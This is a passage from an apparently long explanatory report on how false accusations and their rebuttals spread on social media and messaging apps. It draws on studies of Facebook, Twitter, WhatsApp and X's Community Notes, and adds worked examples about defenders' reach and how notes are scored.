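In 2011, people posted a false message claiming that Facebook was about to start charging its users about 12.7 million times. Plain warnings that it was a hoax were copied about 5,000 times in total, while three parodies reached 8.6 million copies. One parody told readers to dance the Macarena naked on the dining table to keep their accounts free. About 65 per cent of the people who passed on the most popular parody had at least one friend who had posted the original, so it was circulating among people likely to have seen the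 hoax. A principal accused of racism can hardly answer with a joke, but the episode shows that corrections can spread if they give people a reason to pass them on, which most do not.

### True and false stories on Twitter

The larger Twitter study comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) covers about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which around three million people tweeted some 4.5 million times. The researchers used a method similar to the one used at Facebook. They collected replies that linked to any of six fact-checking sites, traced each reply back to the tweet it answered, and gathered that tweet's retweets. The six sites agreed with one another on at least 95 per cent of verdicts.

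False stories went further on every measure. True stories were rarely retweeted by more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades were routinely retweeted by between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to be retweeted by 1,500 people, and twenty times as long to reach a depth of ten retweets. False political stories spread fastest of all. However, the headline figures describe the largest cascades, and the great majority of false cascades stayed small too.

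False stories spread more than true ones even though the people who spread them had fewer followers on average and were less active. When such differences were taken into account, a false story was 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Automated accounts did not explain the gap either, because they sped up true and false stories about equally. Vosoughi and colleagues suggest novelty as an explanation. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. However, they do not claim that novelty causes people to retweet.

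The study compared false stories with true stories about other things. It did not track rebuttals, so its results don't prove that a correction cannot catch up with a lie, although they are often quoted as proof. A rebuttal might do worse than an average true story, since it repeats something people have already heard and makes it less exciting. But it might do better among people who know the target and want to hear how the matter was resolved.

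### What remains when the cascades are the same size

The Twitter study is best remembered for its finding that falsehood travels "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly" than truth. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) asked whether these were separate findings. A cascade of 10,000 people can have longer chains of sharing and more people at each step than a cascade of 50. If false stories grow larger, they will look deeper and broader even if they pass from person to person in the same way as true ones.

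To test this, they drew samples of true and false cascades of matching size from the same Twitter data, and the differences in shape disappeared. If a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell which was which from the pattern of sharing, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The method can detect differences in shape, since they remained when the researchers applied it to videos, images, news and petitions.

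False stories do still reach more people than true ones, most likely because each person who sees one is more inclined to pass it on. Juul explains in the lecture slides *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* why this fits standard epidemic models. In those models, a disease's infectiousness affects how likely an outbreak is to reach a given size, but among outbreaks of the same size, it does not affect how likely any particular tree of infections is.

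Small differences in infectiousness can greatly change the size of a cascade. If each sharer prompts 0.9 further shares on average, the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 shares, including the first. A rebuttal that cuts sharing by a tenth, to 0.81, nearly halves the average to 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. For a less infectious rumour, at 0.5, the same proportional cut only reduces the average from 2 to about 1.8.

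That arithmetic assumes that every viewer sees the rebuttal. On Facebook in 2013, about one reshare in 290 carried a Snopes link. Even if each link had stopped all further sharing from the post above it, the average in the first example would have fallen from 10 to about 9.7. A friend's comment under one copy helps with the people who see that copy, but to affect the whole cascade, the rebuttal has to appear under most copies or reach people before they share.

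Ugander concludes that if platforms throttled accounts with many followers, or flagged stories that had passed through long chains of sharing, they would slow true stories as much as false ones, because both spread through the same kinds of paths. Ugander prefers measures that make people less inclined to share a falsehood, such as asking them to consider whether it is accurate. A platform also cannot tell from the pattern of sharing that an accusation against an individual target is false, so somebody has to look at what it says.

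### Why Facebook's true rumours did better

In the Facebook study, true rumours averaged 163 shares per upload and false ones 108, which seems to contradict the Twitter study. The difference is probably due partly to who uploaded the rumours. Facebook pages, which organisations and public figures use to address their followers, started 62.6 per cent of the true cascades but 49.3 per cent of the false ones. Pages tend to have bigger audiences, and they started 94 per cent of all photo cascades with at least 100 reshares. True rumours could therefore collect more shares per upload even if each viewer was no more likely to share them. Friggeri and colleagues report these figures but do not test this explanation.

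The averages of 163 and 108 are also uncertain, because they depend on an estimate of how many small uploads the method missed. The cascades that the team observed averaged about 3,700 shares each, because big cascades are much more likely to attract a Snopes link. Because the 163 and 108 are averages per upload, they don't reflect how often people uploaded each kind of rumour. Among the cascades the team detected, false rumours outnumbered true ones by about seven to one.

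Vosoughi and colleagues add in a note that the Facebook sample was smaller and ended in 2013, before false news became more common, and that true and false rumours on Facebook hardly differed in depth. Another reason to be careful with both studies is that their "true rumours" are stranger than ordinary news, since a true story gets onto Snopes because it sounds as though it might be false.

### Who sees both the falsehood and the rebuttal

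Researchers can't tell from share counts whether the people who saw a falsehood also saw its rebuttal. They need records of what individuals looked at. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, uses such records from 2,525 Americans who had agreed to let a survey company log the web pages they visited in the five weeks or so around the vote.

In that time 44.3 per cent of them visited at least one website that journalists and researchers had classed as untrustworthy, and 25.3 per cent visited a fact-checking site. In all, 18.6 per cent of the sample did both, about two in five of those who had visited an untrustworthy site. But these people were mostly reading fact-checks of something else. The team matched some of the false articles to specific fact-checks, and of the 111 people who had read one of these articles, three had also read the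 matching fact-check.

That is 2.7 per cent, well below the 10 per cent of early viewers whom the rebuttal reaches in the containment model's starting case. The figure rests on only three people, so the true share could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. People also seldom looked for more information. They searched Google within 30 seconds after only 2 per cent of visits to untrustworthy sites, compared with 4 per cent of visits to serious news sites.

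The records cover only web browsers on computers, so they leave out phones, what people read inside the Facebook feed, television, and conversation. Someone whose brother told them the story was false would count as never having seen a rebuttal. Guess and colleagues say that researchers need to find out how much of this correction happens in conversation. The study is therefore good evidence that professional fact-checks did not reach their intended audience, but it is weak evidence on whether corrections from friends reach people.

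*Co-spread of Misinformation and Fact-Checking Content During the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2020), which covers December 2019 to early May 2020, finds that fact-checks spread in much the same way as falsehoods and reduced them. But there were far more falsehoods, and people stopped sharing the fact-checks sooner. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* (2020) also finds that tweets carrying professional fact-checks were few and did not spread far. But its collection of about 155,000 pandemic tweets contains nearly equal numbers of false claims and refutations, around 33,000 of each. This is more balanced than Alani and Burel's three-to-one ratio, partly because the count includes anyone who argued back. Neither ratio measures whether the people who read a falsehood also read its refutation.

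False posts can keep circulating on WhatsApp after fact-checkers have debunked them. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) finds that 60 of 158 false posts circulating in Indian groups had already been fact-checked, as had 17 of 53 in Indonesia and 20 of 64 in Colombia. Fact-checkers had debunked some of the same items every year since 2016. Group members very rarely corrected one another, either because the rebuttals never reached the groups or because nobody there thought them worth posting.

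### The 2022 midterm elections

Most of these studies start from claims that fact-checkers had already examined, so every falsehood in the sample has a rebuttal. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) instead began with 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories, covering 1.8 million posts, that academic monitoring teams had spotted on Twitter during the 2022 American midterm elections. They then searched Google for a fact-check of each story, as an ordinary reader might.

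Researchers found a fact-check for 63 of the stories, or 47 per cent. Whether a story was fact-checked depended more on its subject than on how quickly it spread. Fact-checkers covered all nine stories about statistically improbable results but only six of the 32 about people being kept from voting. When a fact-check appeared, the median delay was four days, and on average 79 per cent of the posts about the story had already gone out. That is close to the 80 per cent of early viewers assumed in the containment model's starting case, although posts are not the same as views.

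Fact-checks made up less than 1.2 per cent of the conversation about these stories. People who shared a fact-check nearly always did so within their own political camp. These figures only measure sharing, so people in the other camp may have seen the fact-checks without sharing them. But they suggest that a rebuttal tends to circulate among people who share the poster's outlook.

This case also favoured fact-checkers, because the United States has more fact-checking organisations than any other country and they give elections their full attention.

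### From followers to recommendations

Later studies differ on whether false content outpaces true content. *A study on information disorders on social networks* (2023), which covers the Chilean protests and the pandemic, finds that false content on Twitter took two hours to reach a size that true content reached in six. The study traced this spread through replies, which were only a fifth of the interactions. *People Still Care About Facts* (Ceschin, Shrestha and colleagues, 2020) finds that among 2.1 million tweets, factual ones drew more engagement than misleading ones. These results could both be right if a typical false post does worse than a typical true one but the few most successful false posts spread faster than everything else.

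A cascade also no longer means what it did on Twitter in the 2010s, when a retweet passed a story to the retweeter's followers and researchers could treat the follower network as its route. X's "For You" feed now starts from roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user does not follow. Li and Gao (2026) argue in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that observational studies cannot show whether people prefer falsehoods or the ranking system favours them. The conclusion that people rather than robots were responsible for the gap does not account for the ranking system.

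X published much of its ranking code in 2023, and Li and Gao rebuilt it. The system predicts how likely a user is to like, repost or reply to a post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds the results. A post can therefore rank highly on quick reactions alone, even if hardly anyone is expected to write a considered reply. In Li and Gao's data from the 2024 election, replies made up 33 per cent of engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46 per cent for posts linking to reliable sources that had the same total engagement. The unreliable posts did not necessarily get more engagement overall, but in simulation they got more exposure than they would have under a rule that required some thoughtful responses first. Adjusting the weights did little to change that.

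This is a simulation, because the two researchers had no access to X's internal logs. In the earlier studies, Facebook's staff could observe what happened in 2013, and a university team could do the same up to 2017 with Twitter's cooperation. Outsiders in 2026 had to reconstruct the system and run it themselves.

Under the published formula, people who defend a target in the replies may help spread the accusation. The 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like. X cut that to ten times in August 2026, if the weight for a like stayed the same. Rebuttals count as replies just as praise does, so a post likely to start an argument gains exposure from the people arguing against it. Li and Gao propose holding a post back until the system expects enough replies and quotations, but this would not help here, because a shocking accusation against a well-liked teacher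 would easily pass that test.

For the network view, the change in the feed matters more than the exact weights. A stranger who sees the accusation through a recommendation may follow nobody who knows the target, in which case a friend's rebuttal would reach them only if the platform recommended it too.

### Accusations against private people

Almost all of this evidence concerns claims that fact-checkers had noticed, and they seldom notice a private person's case. The Facebook study sampled cascades that had attracted a Snopes link. If each share of a rumour has a probability *p* of attracting such a link, a cascade of *n* shares has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of entering the sample. For false rumours *p* was about 0.0035, so a cascade of 1,000 shares had a 97 per cent chance of being included and one of 50 shares had about a 16 per cent chance. An accusation that Snopes has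 never written about has a *p* of zero and would not appear however many people shared it.

In the midterm study, too, the typical story that fact-checkers examined had drawn more posts (9,613) than the typical story they ignored (1,687). The monitoring teams had already discarded stories that had spread very little, which would include most rumours about one member of staff at one school.

Vosoughi and colleagues checked whether their result depended on fact-checkers' choices. Three students investigated a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the patterns were nearly identical. That is reassuring about rumours in general, but the students decided what was true with simple web searches, which could not have settled a case like Eiswert's.

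The corrections in these studies also cited a source, as when Facebook commenters linked to an article that somebody else had researched. Eiswert's former colleagues had no such link. The 2013 figures may therefore overstate how often people delete a falsehood when a friend can offer only their word. They could also understate it, since a person may be quicker to take down a slur on a neighbour than a false tip about mirrors.

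None of the studies records how viewers are connected to the person accused, so their data do not distinguish a parent at the school from a stranger. They also do not cover email, staff meetings or conversations at the school gate. A rebuttal that makes up 1 per cent of the posts about an accusation might therefore have missed nearly everyone who mattered, or might have reached all of the accused person's colleagues within hours.

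## Who speaks up for the target, and who hears them

Friends know the target, which gives them a reason to speak and something to say, such as that they worked in the next office for six years. If they also know the reader, the reader will notice their defence and treat it as more than a stranger's opinion. Whether they know the people who saw the falsehood depends on how far it spread.

The two ties can occur in any combination.

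| | Knows the reader | Does not know the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | A colleague talks to another colleague | A colleague replies under a stranger's post |
| Does not know the target | A husband tells his wife that the clip was a fake | A user disputes a post about someone they have never met |

In Pikesville, Sharon's husband could correct her from the car without knowing the principal. Former colleagues who knew the principal vouched for him, but most people who had heard the clip did not know those colleagues. People with ties to the target do not always defend them. A former pupil with some 900,000 followers, who had the best access to both sides, called for the principal's dismissal.

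### Strangers under a public post

Many people dispute false posts on public platforms, and most of them probably know neither the post's subject nor its other readers. *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation* is the source of the figure quoted earlier, that ordinary users wrote 96 per cent of the Twitter posts refuting COVID-19 falsehoods. Its team collected English-language tweets from the first months of 2020 about fake cures, such as garlic, and about the theory that 5G masts caused the disease. Two researchers labelled 4,800 tweets by hand, and a classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest.

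The 96 per cent is a share of refutations, not of falsehoods, so it would be the same if ordinary people had answered only one false tweet in a hundred. The crowd was also broadly defined. A tweet counted as professional only if it came from a fact-checking organisation's account and linked to one of 89 claims that such organisations had examined, so a hospital or a health ministry would have counted as part of the crowd. About two-thirds of the refutations linked to no evidence, and these tended to be angrier and more abusive. The lack of evidence did little harm when the claim was about garlic, because anyone could look it up, but the credibility of a reply such as "she would never do that" depends entirely on who wrote it.

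People who push back have only slightly larger audiences than the people they oppose. *Angry but Accurate* compares 68,815 tweets that disputed COVID-19 falsehoods with 195,922 that supported them, and finds that the disputing accounts were older and had more followers. If one tweet were drawn at random from each group, the disputing account would have more followers about 53 times in 100.

Replies also come quickly. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts that received a Community Note. They counted a comment as fact-checking if it disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence. On 99.4 per cent of the posts, such a comment appeared before anyone wrote a note. The median time to the first such comment was six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note.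 By the time the typical note was written, the average post had about 70 of these comments and the median post about 15.

That is a good result for speed, but the sample includes only posts that somebody eventually thought worth a note. A false accusation that only the target's acquaintances would recognise as false might never get into it. The 99.4 per cent is also less distinctive than it sounds, because 79 per cent of 100 posts with no notes also drew a fact-checking comment within two hours. Those posts had about 950 comments each, and with that many comments almost any post will attract an objection, or something that a classifier mistakes for one. The two groups differ more in the share of comments that were fact-checking, which was 15 per cent on the misleading posts and about 1.5 per cent on the posts without notes.

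Zhang and colleagues also found that posts lacking context drew more of these comments, perhaps because a reader can easily supply a missing date or place. Posts that note-writers had marked as unverified claims drew fewer. A stranger can hardly verify a recording of a private conversation, so an accusation based on one may draw fewer of these comments than a miscaptioned war video. Links to fact-checking sites appeared in the comments under only 359 of the 1,841 posts.

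### How often the objectors are right

The classifier used by Zhang and colleagues detects attempts at correction but cannot distinguish accurate corrections from inaccurate ones. They warn that a true post about a violent event could fill up with plausible comments calling it fake. A target who posts a truthful denial could face the same problem.

*Social Correction on Social Media* tests accuracy directly, with 150 Australian undergraduates. Each student saw 20 tweets, half of them false. For each tweet, they judged whether it was true, rated their confidence, wrote a comment and said whether they would really post it. They would have posted a disputing comment on 21 per cent of the tweets they thought false, and an endorsing comment on 26 per cent of those they thought true. They were also more cautious about disputing, with an average confidence of 78 out of 100 when they would have posted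 the objection and 59 when they would have kept it to themselves. This caution went with greater accuracy, as 79 per cent of the disputing comments were aimed at false tweets, while 68 per cent of the endorsements went to true ones.

The 79 per cent figure depends on how many of the tweets were false. There were equal numbers of true and false tweets, and the students disputed the false ones almost four times as often. If only one tweet in ten had been false, and the students had disputed true and false tweets at the same rates, only about 29 per cent of their objections would have been correct. A reader who sees somebody dispute an accusation therefore cannot assume that the objector is probably right, because that depends on how many accusations of that kind are true, which most readers don't know.

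These findings do not show who reads the objections. If someone reads five random comments under one of the misleading posts in the X study, and 15 per cent of the comments dispute the post, the chance of seeing at least one objection is about 56 per cent. But platforms do not show comments at random, and people who scroll past the post without opening it see none. The most popular posts also had a slightly smaller proportion of fact-checking comments, although they had far more in total.

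### Silence in WhatsApp groups

Members of a private WhatsApp group usually know one another, so someone who replies to a falsehood there is usually known to its readers, and the reply appears in the same chat. Replies of this kind lowered belief in rumours in Badrinathan and Chauchard's invented chats, but they can help only if someone writes one.

People seldom dispute false claims in their group chats. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* draws on messages that 180 people in India, Indonesia and Colombia agreed to share from their groups. Among 275 false messages, annotators found members disputing the claim in no more than two. The annotators saw only the ten messages before and after each one, so they would have missed later replies and any sent privately to the sender. A private reply, though, would not correct the claim for the rest of the group.

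Kiran Garimella, who led that study, found a higher rate of correction in another, *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp* (2023). He searched two collections of Indian group chats for the word "fake", its misspellings and its translations. One collection held 725 public groups, made up mostly of strangers who supported the same political party. The other held 417 private groups of party workers who generally knew one another. Annotators read the results in context and kept those that corrected something untrue, leaving 1,250 corrections in the public groups and 84 in the private ones. Members of the private groups corrected an estimated 11 per cent of the false posts.

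People were more likely to correct someone they often talked to. Pairs in which one person corrected the other had exchanged far more messages than random pairs. In the private groups about half the corrections were polite, and insults were rare. One member wrote, "I really wish it was true but it is fake brother". Others wrote only "fake", and such replies nearly always disappeared under later messages. Correction did not do much to reform the sender, as 62 per cent of those corrected in the private groups later posted at least one more falsehood.

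Garimella found that members of the public groups mostly corrected election rumours, scams and false stories that hurt their own party, and often left false stories about other parties alone. One member objected to an edited photograph of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and complained that a rival party was trying to ruin Gandhi's reputation. In the private groups, Garimella found only three corrections of falsehoods that suited the group's politics. Members spoke up out of loyalty to the target, as the network view expects, but the target was a politician they had probably never met. Hardly any groups outside a teacher's own circle include someone who feels that loyalty to the teacher.

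Accusations against unknown people do circulate in these chats. Garimella's example of a successful correction is a reply to a forwarded picture of alleged child kidnappers. Such rumours have led to dozens of killings in India. In Colombia, a false story about escaped convicts who abduct children has circulated since 2016, often with photographs of the supposed criminals. *Global Patterns* records versions of it in distant groups on the same day. A friend of someone in those photographs would have to belong to each of the groups to defend them there.

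People may encounter the most falsehoods in the groups where a friend is least likely to be present. In two nationally representative surveys in Brazil, Kalogeropoulos and Rossini (2025), in *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, found that people who belonged to groups where they had no ties were more exposed to misinformation and more inclined to believe it. The surveys show a correlation, so such groups may spread more falsehoods, or people already drawn to falsehoods may join more groups of strangers.

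Close ties can also discourage people from speaking up. *What Explains the Spread of Misinformation in Online Personal Messaging Networks?* (2024) uses interviews with 102 people in the United Kingdom to examine how far the wish to avoid conflict explains people's reactions when those close to them share something false. *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), a working paper by Irene Pasquetto's team, draws on 60 interviews in Nigeria and India. Nearly everyone asked said they were willing to check a doubtful message before forwarding it, but few could give a recent example of doing so. Most would correct only a close friend, because they felt it was not "their place" to correct anyone else. Some Nigerians said that custom discouraged them from correcting older people or those of higher status. The team identified only four people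 who routinely corrected others: two journalists, an academic librarian and a retired professor.

Rank may also matter in a workplace. If a head of department is spreading the accusation, a junior colleague who knows it is false has more to lose by speaking up than a friend outside the organisation, but the friend has nobody there to tell.

### Passing a rebuttal on

Friends can also extend a rebuttal's reach by persuading others to forward it. Pasquetto and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with mobile internet users in Nigeria, India and Pakistan, part of the same project as the finding about close contacts and political allies described earlier. About 1,800 to 2,000 people took part in each country, and roughly 950 in each passed the attention checks.

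Participants gave the first name of a real person. Their assigned group determined whether this was a close friend or relative or a casual acquaintance, and whether the person strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with them about politics. They then read a false story that favoured their own political side, followed by a correction, and imagined that the person they had named had sent the correction. It came as text, an image or a voice message, making 12 versions in all, although the team could not compare formats in Nigeria. Participants rated how much they believed the story before and after the correction, and how likely they were to share the correction, from 1 (not at all likely) to 5 (very likely).

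In India and Pakistan, people were more willing to pass on a correction if the sender was close to them or shared their politics, and most willing if both were true. Voice messages held attention better than text or images and changed more minds, perhaps because participants were used to sending and hearing them all day.

People were more likely to pass on a correction for a close friend than for an acquaintance, but only if they thought it was accurate. The evidence that closeness caused the extra sharing is limited to participants who passed the attention checks. Participants also reported only what they would do with an imaginary message. Interviews from the same project suggest that fewer would share a real one, because people find sending a correction stressful and unusual.

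For a target, the experiment's main limitation is that it varied the relationship between the sender of a correction and its reader, but not the relationship between the sender and the person in the story. Readers were not told, for instance, whether the friend sending the correction had once shared an office with the politician it defended. Knowing this might make the correction more convincing, or it might make the friend look biased.

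The working paper also points out that people in close, like-minded groups mostly see things they already agree with, so a correction passes most easily between people who were ready to accept it. A rebuttal may spread quickly through a group that likes the target, but to get into a group that has turned against the target, it needs a person whom the members trust and who is willing to disagree with them.

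### Two hundred contacts

An invented case shows how much depends on overlap between audiences. Nadia is an accountant at a firm with 150 other employees. Someone posts a cloned recording in which she seems to admit to stealing from a client, and 500,000 people hear it, including everyone at the firm. Her phone contacts are 120 colleagues and 80 relatives and friends. Of these, 15 colleagues and five friends defend her.

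Suppose any two people at the firm have a one in ten chance of talking in the following week. The chance that a colleague talks to none of the 15 defenders is then 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. The other 79 per cent of colleagues hear at least one person stand up for her, including most of those whose opinion affects her job.

If each of the 20 defenders also posts a message to 300 followers, the messages reach at most 6,000 people. That is 1.2 per cent of the exposed audience, assuming that no followers overlap and that all of them heard the recording. The real share would be lower, because the defenders know one another and share many followers, and plenty of their followers never heard the recording. Even ten times as many readers, under the same generous assumptions, would leave 88 per cent of the audience unreached.

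The 79 per cent figure for the office depends on the defenders being scattered through it. If all 15 work in Nadia's own department of 30, the other 15 people there will all hear them. But the remaining 120 employees might each have only a 3 per cent chance of talking to any one defender, in which case 37 per cent of them would hear a defence. The share of all her colleagues who hear one would then fall to about 44 per cent. One person who is friendly with two departments could help her more than several extra defenders in her own.

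In the scattered version, the average colleague hears from one or two defenders, but some hear from four or five. Long before social media, sociologists were arguing about whether a fifth defender adds anything.

### Gossip as a check or as an echo

James Coleman, an American sociologist (unrelated to the work on Community Notes), thought close networks keep reputations accurate. His *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988) calls a network closed when a person's contacts also know one another. If Nadia's manager and clients know one another, they can compare notes and punish her together for cheating any of them, so she has a reason to behave and they have a reason to trust her. His best-known example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where merchants let one another take away bags of valuable stones to inspect, with no formal guarantee. Most of the merchants belonged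 to the same community, so a thief would have lost family and religious ties as well as business.

By this argument, a closed network should help the target of a fabricated accusation. Its members have watched the target for years and can pool their observations. They can also punish a liar, which should make members careful about what they repeat.

Ronald Burt, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, accepts that stories circulate more in closed networks but doubts that they become more accurate. In *Bandwidth and Echo* (2001) he compares two accounts. On the bandwidth account, more connections carry more information, so people in a closed network know one another better. On the echo account, people politely tend to choose stories about a colleague that fit what the listener already seems to think, and the listener mistakes this agreement for new evidence. Mild approval then grows into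 trust, and mild doubt into distrust, though no one has learned much new.

Suppose Nadia's manager thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the recording is genuine, or odds of 3 to 2. Three colleagues each recall something about her that would be twice as likely if she were dishonest. If the three recollections are independent, and each colleague would have mentioned a favourable one just as readily, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and the manager should be 92 per cent sure. But if each colleague has both good and bad memories of her and offers a bad one because the manager looks suspicious, the recollections are not evidence either way and the manager should stay at 60 per cent. The manager cannot easily tell which has happened.

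The same thing could work in her favour, since a manager who begins by trusting her will hear mostly about her honesty and may end up too certain of it. In an earlier study of managers at a large American technology firm, Burt and Marc Knez (1995) found that shared contacts strengthened trust between people who were already close and made distrust more likely between those who were not close.

The WhatsApp evidence fits Burt better. Members of the groups Garimella studied challenged rumours that hurt their own side but seldom those that suited it, and most people who were corrected in the private groups kept posting falsehoods. Chadwick's work on small messaging groups helps explain why. Members often trust close friends and relatives because of the relationship, and less because anyone can check what they share. That trust helps friends who forward the accusation as much as friends who defend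 the target.

Still, a rumour about a national politician is a weak test of James Coleman's argument. The party workers had no first-hand knowledge of the politicians and lost nothing by being wrong, whereas the diamond merchants knew the person they were judging and stood to lose from a mistake. Nadia's colleagues are somewhere in between. They have worked with her, but most of them would lose very little by dismissing an honest accountant.

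Fabrication also weakens the mechanism he relied on, because a closed network can punish a liar only if its members know who lied. In Pikesville, the forger was on the same staff as the principal he targeted, but he sent the clip from an anonymous account and the voice sounded like the principal's, so the community blamed the principal. Members can still hold whoever forwards a recording to account, but that person can usually say, with some justification, that it sounded real.

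Deciding between the two accounts would take a study that follows one accused person's friends from the accusation to the rebuttal, which none of the work by Pasquetto's team, Garimella or Zhang's team does. It would have to record who knew the target before the attack, what each of them thought, who spoke and to whom, and which listeners had already heard the falsehood. If James Coleman is right, colleagues who know one another well should move towards the truth whatever they believed at the start. If Burt is right, offices that liked the target and offices that did not should move further apart in their opinions, even after hearing the same denial.

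## Whether Community Notes and AI fact-checkers close the gap

A platform can put a defence directly under the accusation, where it will reach strangers whom the target's colleagues can't. X has tried this with Community Notes on a larger scale than any other company. Because it publishes the notes, the ratings and the code, researchers can measure how often the system works and how long it takes.

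### From a draft to a displayed note

Volunteers write and rate the notes. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, they need an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. Newcomers can rate notes but not write them. X raises a newcomer's score when their ratings match a note's final verdict, and they can write notes once their score reaches five.

A Community Notes writer picks a post on X, marks it as potentially misleading or not misleading, and explains why in up to 280 characters, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. Every note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and needs at least five ratings before X will consider showing it.

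X does not simply average the ratings, because the larger political camp would then win every dispute. About once an hour it fits this model to all the ratings so far:

**predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

- The *overall mean* is the average rating across the whole system.
- The *rater intercept* is how generous this rater tends to be.
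- The *note intercept* is how helpful people find this note once the other terms have been allowed for.
- The two *factors* place the rater and the note on a single scale of opinion. If both are on the same side, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they are on opposite sides it lowers it.

Raters' positions in Community Notes come entirely from how they have rated earlier notes, not from anyone labelling them as left or right (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*).

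An invented example shows what kind of note the model rewards. The overall mean is 0.2, and two raters each have an intercept of 0.1 but sit on opposite sides, with factors of 0.6 and −0.6. For a partisan note with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.6, the model predicts ratings of 0.76 from the first rater and 0.04 from the second. For a note with an intercept of 0.45 and a factor of 0.1, it predicts 0.81 and 0.69. The first rater likes both notes about equally, but only the second note appeals to both raters.

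According to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, a successful note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. The partisan note above fails the intercept and factor tests, and the other note passes them. X holds a successful note back for 30 to 60 minutes before showing it under the post. The note's status can still change until two weeks after it was written, when X locks it. X's guide adds that only notes calling a post potentially misleading are eligible. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, inspected the published code in August 2026 and found the filter that enforces this rule.

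The number of ratings matters as well as their quality. The model pulls each note's intercept towards zero, and Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as adding about nine ratings from people who saw no merit in the note. In the example above, the mean and the rater's generosity already account for 0.3, so a click on "helpful" contributes the remaining 0.7. If every rater clicks "helpful", the note needs 12 ratings to reach 0.40. If one in five clicks "not helpful", and those raters are split evenly between the two sides, it needs 36. Since November 2025 X has also run a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which can publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has assessed them.

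### What a displayed note does

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimate in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*. They followed 40,078 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post that later displayed a note with a combination of posts that did not, weighted to match its engagement over time until the note appeared. After notes appeared, posts received an estimated 45.7 per cent fewer reposts, 43.5 per cent fewer likes and 14.0 per cent fewer views than they would have without them.

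Those figures cover only the period after the note. Over a post's whole life the reductions were much smaller, about 12 per cent for reposts and 6 per cent for views, because so much of the spread had already happened. The fall in views after the note corresponds to *c* in the containment model. Replacing the model's assumed value of one half with the measured 14 per cent cuts containment in the starting case from 950 people to 770.

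The gap between reposts and views makes sense because someone who reads the note can decide not to pass the post on, but X's feed can go on recommending it. A view with a note attached is still better for the target than one without, since the viewer gets the rebuttal together with the accusation.

An artificial comparison of this kind can't separate a note's effect from that of another event at the same time. If the police clear a target at noon, raters may agree on a note by two o'clock, but people would have shared the accusation less that afternoon even without the note. X's own randomised test avoids this problem. In it, users who could see notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or share the posts that carried them, according to Mohammadi and colleagues' review.

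Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, tested the effect of the whole programme in two ways and found no significant reduction in engagement with either. They compared reposts and likes before and after notes became visible to everyone in the United States on 6 October 2022 and to the rest of the world on 11 December. They also compared misleading tweets that displayed a note with misleading tweets that did not.

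These results can all be right. The roll-out affected every misleading tweet that attracted a note, but Mohammadi and colleagues find that only 13.55 per cent of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. If a displayed note removes 12 per cent of a post's lifetime reposts, the average reduction across all posts with proposed notes is under 2 per cent. That would be very hard to detect in data where a few tweets collect thousands of times more reposts than the rest.

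The lack of difference between tweets with and without displayed notes is harder to explain, because every tweet in the first group had one. But the team counted total reposts and likes, including those from before the note appeared, and their data end in April 2023, when the worldwide programme was four months old.

The same paper shows that a change in the sample can look like an effect. After the worldwide launch, engagement fell for both true and false tweets that contributors had checked. But contributors had begun checking different people, and the fall disappeared when Chuai and colleagues looked only at authors whom contributors had checked both before and after the launch.

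### How many false posts get a note, and how late

In the first four years of Community Notes, 8.3 per cent of notes reached helpful status and 87.7 per cent never left "Needs More Ratings". Between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, contributors wrote 857,256 notes and X published 91,670 of them, a slightly higher share of 10.7 per cent. Writing more notes about a post does not guarantee that one will be published. Contributors wrote 90 notes about the police mugshot Donald Trump posted in August 2023, more than for any other post in the first four years, and none of them reached helpful status.

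Several teams have measured the delays, over different periods and from different starting points. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) covered only notes on health claims.

| Interval | Median delay |
|---|---|
| From a post to its first helpful note, 2023 to mid-2025 (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | 15.3 hours |
| From the writing of a note to helpful status, same period (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | 6.2 hours |
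| From a health post to the first note written about it (Wu and colleagues) | 10.4 hours |
| From that first note to the first verdict on it (Wu and colleagues) | 7.2 hours |
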